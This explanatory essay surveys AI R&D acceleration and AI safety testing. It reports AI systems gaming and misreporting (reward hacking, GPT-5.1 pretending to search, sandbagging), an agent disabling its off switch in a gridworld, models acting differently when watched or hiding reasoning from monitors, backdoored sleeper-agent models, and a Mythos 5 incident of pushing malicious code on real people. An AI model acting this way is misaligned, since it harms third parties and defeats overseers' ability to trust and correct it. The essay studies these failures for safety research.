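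METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. They also can't easily use released models to check the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace.

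If the estimate is right, Anthropic's researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through better software and more computing power for training. If each used to provide half of the progress and computing power keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Better software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If software progress grows with the square root of each, researchers have to work nine times as fast to triple it. Cotra's range is four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, because the easier improvements have already been made.

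These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions, but they show that even at Anthropic, much of the speed-up in researchers' work does not lead to faster model improvement, because training and experiments still limit the pace.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes AI's share. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but a company whose researchers had become faster would also want to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to:

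$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

Here $L$ is research work, by people or AI, and $C$ is computing power for research. Tripling progress through $L$ alone requires multiplying $L$ by about 7.4, but if $C$ also triples, $L$ only has to triple. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share falls below 50%. This argument rests on Anthropic's incentives rather than a measurement of $C$, but it seems strong enough to make the 80% figure doubtful. It casts less doubt on the finding that progress has sped up.

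METR's result is consistent with the evidence from hospitals. Anthropic can approve its own experiments, run them on its own computers and score many of them automatically, so it avoids most of the steps that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Their examples are therefore weak evidence that progress inside AI companies will stay slow. But METR studied only one company, and mainly tasks with a clear score. It reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, and it was unsure how far the gains extend to less clearly defined work. If progress on benchmarks became twice as fast, it could soon produce a model that reviews code well enough to clear the queue in Chen and Stratton's firms, but rentosertib's trial would still take about as long as it does now.

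## Safety tests of AI models and their behaviour in use

Tests of coding or mathematics measure a model's abilities, but developers also need to know how it tends to behave, such as whether it will lie about its work or ignore a limit its user has set. Such behaviour is hard to study in ordinary use because it may occur only once in a million conversations, hurt somebody, or require a more capable model. Safety researchers therefore build simplified settings where the behaviour is frequent and harmless, or deliberately train a model to show it.

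### Gridworlds with a hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of worlds no larger than 10 by 10 squares, in which a learning program, or agent, moves one square at a time. The researchers chose small worlds to make the learning problem easy and limit confounders, so unsafe behaviour is unlikely to result from poor vision or a difficult task.

Each world has a reward, $R$, from which the agent learns, and a performance function, $R^*$, which measures what the designers want and which the agent never sees. In one world, the agent's route to a goal passes through a corridor where, half the time, an interruption stops it until the episode ends. The agent can disable the interruption by detouring over a button. It gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per time step, for up to 100 steps.

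If the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour takes 14, the detour always earns 36 points. The direct route earns 42 points without an interruption and −100 with one, an average of −29, so an agent trained on this reward learns to take the detour, which disables its off switch. The hidden score counts only episodes without an interruption, so the direct route scores higher, with 42 points to the detour's 36.

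In another world, the agent is penalised for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, and it can see whether one is. The hidden score includes the penalty either way. Leike and colleagues compare this with the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

Leike and colleagues tested two learning programs in simple worlds. Both became good at earning the reward but did badly on the hidden scores, as expected, since neither could find out what those scores measured. Leike and colleagues treat the worlds as minimal checks, because a method that is unsafe there is unlikely to be safe anywhere more complicated. Passing would be much weaker evidence that a method is safe. Applying these failures to a released model requires assuming that its training score also leaves out something its designers care about. That seems a safe assumption because, as Bengio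 and colleagues point out, a model may learn to predict the next word when the developer wants accurate and helpful answers.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into text versions of the same worlds. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The models saw the grid and a list of possible moves but were not told the goal. In the world with the supervisor, all four models' visible scores were 13.5 to 17.1 points higher than their hidden scores.

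The models took the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was there. The penalty is 30 points and the supervisor is present half the time, so any agent that always takes the shortcut will show a gap of about 15 points. The gap is therefore evidence that the models disregarded the penalty, and it doesn't suggest that they behaved better when watched. A good score can also be misleading. One model did very well on the hidden score in the off-switch world because it mistook the interruption square for an item to collect.

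Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models directly on the visible score, which widened the gap. The models were competent enough from the start to find a behaviour that scored well, and they settled on it before discovering the safe route. Larger models (up to 14 billion parameters) and prompts that encouraged exploration didn't solve the problem. Applying this result to released models assumes that much bigger systems, trained on many kinds of task, get stuck in the same way. Outsiders can't easily check this assumption because they can't afford to retrain such systems and don't have the companies' training methods.

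Reward hacking has also appeared by accident in a commercial product. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 learned to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. It learned this because a fault in training had rewarded superficial use of the browser. Since this happened in a released model, there is no need to extrapolate from a research setting, but a single accident can't show which features of the training were necessary for it.

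### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers can test whether safety training removes an unwanted behaviour by first training a model to have it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. The year stood for any sign that testing was over. Standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. Training on examples that provoked the behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, making the behaviour harder to find.

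The experiment tests what happens after a model has such a habit. It doesn't test how likely ordinary training is to produce one, or whether a habit that arose by accident would be equally persistent. Bengio and colleagues likewise caution that this kind of research may not generalise to real-world deployment.

Deliberately flawed models are also useful for testing auditors, because their findings can be checked against a known flaw. This check is not possible with a released model, since nobody knows the right answer in advance. In 2025, another Anthropic team trained a model to exploit known errors in the programs that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four groups of auditors then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three groups found the hidden aim. The fourth failed; it had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, and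 could only send the model questions and read its replies. The result suggests that access matters, but four groups and one model are too few to estimate how often audits succeed.

### Three causes of the evaluation gap

The evaluation gap is the difference between how an AI model performs or behaves in pre-release tests and in real use. Bengio and colleagues attribute it to three limitations of testing.

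Many tests don't measure what they are meant to measure. On a multiple-choice test, a model can find the right answer by a shortcut that would be useless elsewhere, which makes its score too high. Scores can also be too low, since some models in experiments have performed below their ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers may also hesitate to measure a dangerous ability properly, because doing so could mean asking the model to do part of the dangerous work.

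Benchmark scores also fail to predict behaviour in use. The clearest evidence comes from researchers who fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warm versions became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about the same as the originals on benchmarks. Because the researchers changed only the models' manner, the comparison is stronger evidence than one between unrelated products. Another study found unsafe or ambiguous answers among more than 300,000 real medical interactions with models that had strong benchmark scores.

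Finally, nobody can list every way a model might fail. For example, researchers have got past safety training by rewording a harmful request. Better questions would help with the first problem, and the warm models might have failed a test that imitated real conversations, but developers can only write tests for failures they have thought of.

### When a model suspects a test

Unlike bridges and robot arms, which perform the same whether or not they are being tested, language models can work out that a situation is invented from clues such as an implausible story or a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and according to OpenAI it has already influenced the results of tests of whether models behave as intended.

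The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic's own tests, in which investigators examined the model's internal activity. They judged that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of test records, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic and the Institute used different tests, so the gap between Anthropic's 43% and the Institute's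 96% doesn't show how often suspicion leads to action.

Suppose a model misbehaves at rate $m_1$ when it suspects a test and $m_0$ when it doesn't, and that it suspects one in a share $s$ of cases. Its overall rate is:

$$r = s\,m_1 + (1-s)\,m_0$$

This is the same weighting as in the transport formula, with suspicion of a test as the condition. If a model suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 runs and never misbehaves, there are 960 clean runs with suspicion and only 40 without. At 95% confidence, the misbehaviour rate with suspicion, $m_1$, is below about 0.3%, but the rate without it, $m_0$, could be as high as 7%. If the model suspects a test in only 10% of real conversations, its misbehaviour rate in use could then be as high as about 6.5%.

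Bad results are also hard to interpret. A model may do something harmful in a test because it has concluded that no real people are involved, much as people crash cars in video games in ways they never would on a road. In that case the test overstates the danger. The 96% figure is therefore a reason to trust both reassuring and alarming results less, but it doesn't show in which direction either is wrong.

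A model's suspicion that it is being tested would matter much less if it behaved the same way with or without that suspicion, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks this of its models in the document that sets out how they should behave. cheema complains that the company reports how often Mythos 5.2 is aware of being tested but gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

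To find out whether suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers would have to keep the task the same and vary only the signs that it is a test. Comparing runs where the model was suspicious with runs where it wasn't would not be enough, because a contrived scenario can both arouse suspicion and contain an unusually strong temptation, and either could affect the behaviour.

Researchers can also make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The models did little better than chance at telling the test records from records of real use. These models were older than Mythos 5.2, which may be better at telling them apart.

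### The July 2026 incident

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In July 2026, the UK Institute tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

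UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and pressured the maintainer to accept it. The Institute reports that this caused no real-world harm. The simulated network was a safe way to study dangerous behaviour only as long as the model stayed inside it.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated copies of the exercise to find out why the model had acted like this. Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was worst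 in Mythos 5.

This makes the video-game excuse less convincing. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that wrongly decides during a test that real people are simulated could make the same mistake in real use. But the rate, nine runs in 43 or 21% (95% confidence interval about 11% to 35%), would be a poor forecast for ordinary customers because it comes from a hacking exercise without the usual safeguards.

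Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they recognised that they were being tested. Either could explain good behaviour in a test, but only better training gives reason to expect the same behaviour when the models see no sign of a test.

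Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, which occurred during tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected it to the internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had better reason here to think that its targets were simulated, so these cases seem weaker evidence about how it would treat systems it knew to be real.

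In September 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. The Institute has improved its security and monitoring and no longer enables internet access by default. Isolating a test protects bystanders, but it also removes part of the environment agents normally work in, which may make the test easier for them to recognise.

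### Tests built from real conversations

One way to make a test look like real use is to build it from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take conversations that people had with an existing model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next reply, and an automated grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecast for each kind of misbehaviour, $c$, is:

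$$r_c(X) \approx r_c(X \to Y)$$

Here $r_c(X)$ is how often the new model $X$ will misbehave once people use it, and $r_c(X \to Y)$ is how often it misbehaves when continuing conversations that people began with the old model $Y$. After release, OpenAI applies the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models and looked at cases where the rate of some misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Their method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 such cases that allowed a comparison. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were right in 7, about the number expected by chance. Under the new method, the models were also no more likely to suspect a test than they were in real use, presumably because the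 conversations were real up to the last reply.

Forecasts of the actual rates were rougher, generally off by a factor of two to five or less. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the results. In 11 of 20 categories, they were closer than an assumption of no change from the previous model. This is hardly better than chance, because many of the rates had barely moved. The forecasts were closer in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed a lot, which matter most to a developer who wants to know whether a new model has introduced a problem.

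The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of this error arose because the simulated setting, including the model's tools, differed from the real one. If OpenAI had reproduced the setting perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what people asked mattered much less, so better engineering could remove many of the biggest errors.

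The main study left out business customers, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding agent, and it tested one reply at a time. An incident like the one in July, in which a model takes many actions with real tools, would be much harder to reproduce. Very rare behaviour is also hard to find, as rare events on the road were for Google's test cars. A sample of 100,000 conversations will probably not include something a model does once in 10 million, but it would happen about ten times a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. Developers still need invented scenarios to study such cases.

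Outsiders don't have access to OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried forecasting from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people had agreed to share. The forecasts were weaker but still informative. OpenAI notes that the ways people use AI have changed since the chats were collected, and that people may not have shared their more sensitive conversations. Collecting more chats from the same volunteers would not remove this selection effect.

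### Staged release and monitoring

A developer can limit the damage from failures that tests miss by releasing a model to some users before others, or by blocking some of its abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

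Releasing a model in stages, starting with vetted security specialists, resembles the way Waymo chose where its cars would drive, and it has the same weakness when access expands. The specialists use a model differently from the general public, so a first stage without problems is limited evidence that the next will go well. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards also block some harmless requests. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't release it in stages, because anyone can copy and modify the model.

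After release, developers can watch for problems nobody predicted. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using reasoning models to detect and diagnose misbehaviour from users' responses. An angry correction is a useful clue, but users can only complain about errors they notice. For example, someone who gets the right sum from GPT-5.1 has no reason to object that the model only pretended to search.

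Lin and colleagues' warning about crash counts without mileage also applies to reports of such problems, because people will report more problems with a more widely used model. Even rates per conversation are comparable only if people use the models for similar work and are equally likely to report the problems they encounter.

When agents work alone for hours, developers often have a second AI system read the agents' actions and written reasoning. This reasoning is becoming less informative. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, problems that would take a strong competitor in school mathematics about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. OpenAI also found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew they were being monitored. The Institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour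 that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

Searching old records also has limits. Anthropic first looked through about 141,000 test transcripts for cases where Claude had reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January 2026. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further cases as serious. The wider search is fairly reassuring, but the first one missed an incident even though the company knew what it was looking for.

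The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release remain necessary, but that staged deployment and live monitoring should replace them as the main means of control. The argument is persuasive for mistakes that a company can notice and reverse, but much weaker for irreversible harm, because monitoring may detect it only after it has happened.

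### Outside assessors

Developers do most of this testing on their own products, and they have an interest in the result. An outside assessor can check their work, but only with enough access. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) assessed how far it could automate AI research, using the model through its API and some information from Anthropic. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. For a fuller picture, METR refers readers to its later assessment from inside the company, which used much more internal information.

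An assessor inside the company can examine training records and interview staff, and so doesn't have to infer everything from a model's answers. It therefore matters less whether the model recognises a test. Among the groups that audited the deliberately flawed model, the only one that failed was the one without this advantage. But the company controls this access and can withhold details from publication, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence.

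A developer can also refuse pre-release testing. In *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Ticong (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its September release. People who spoke to the Financial Times said the decision caused concern within the British government and the Institute.
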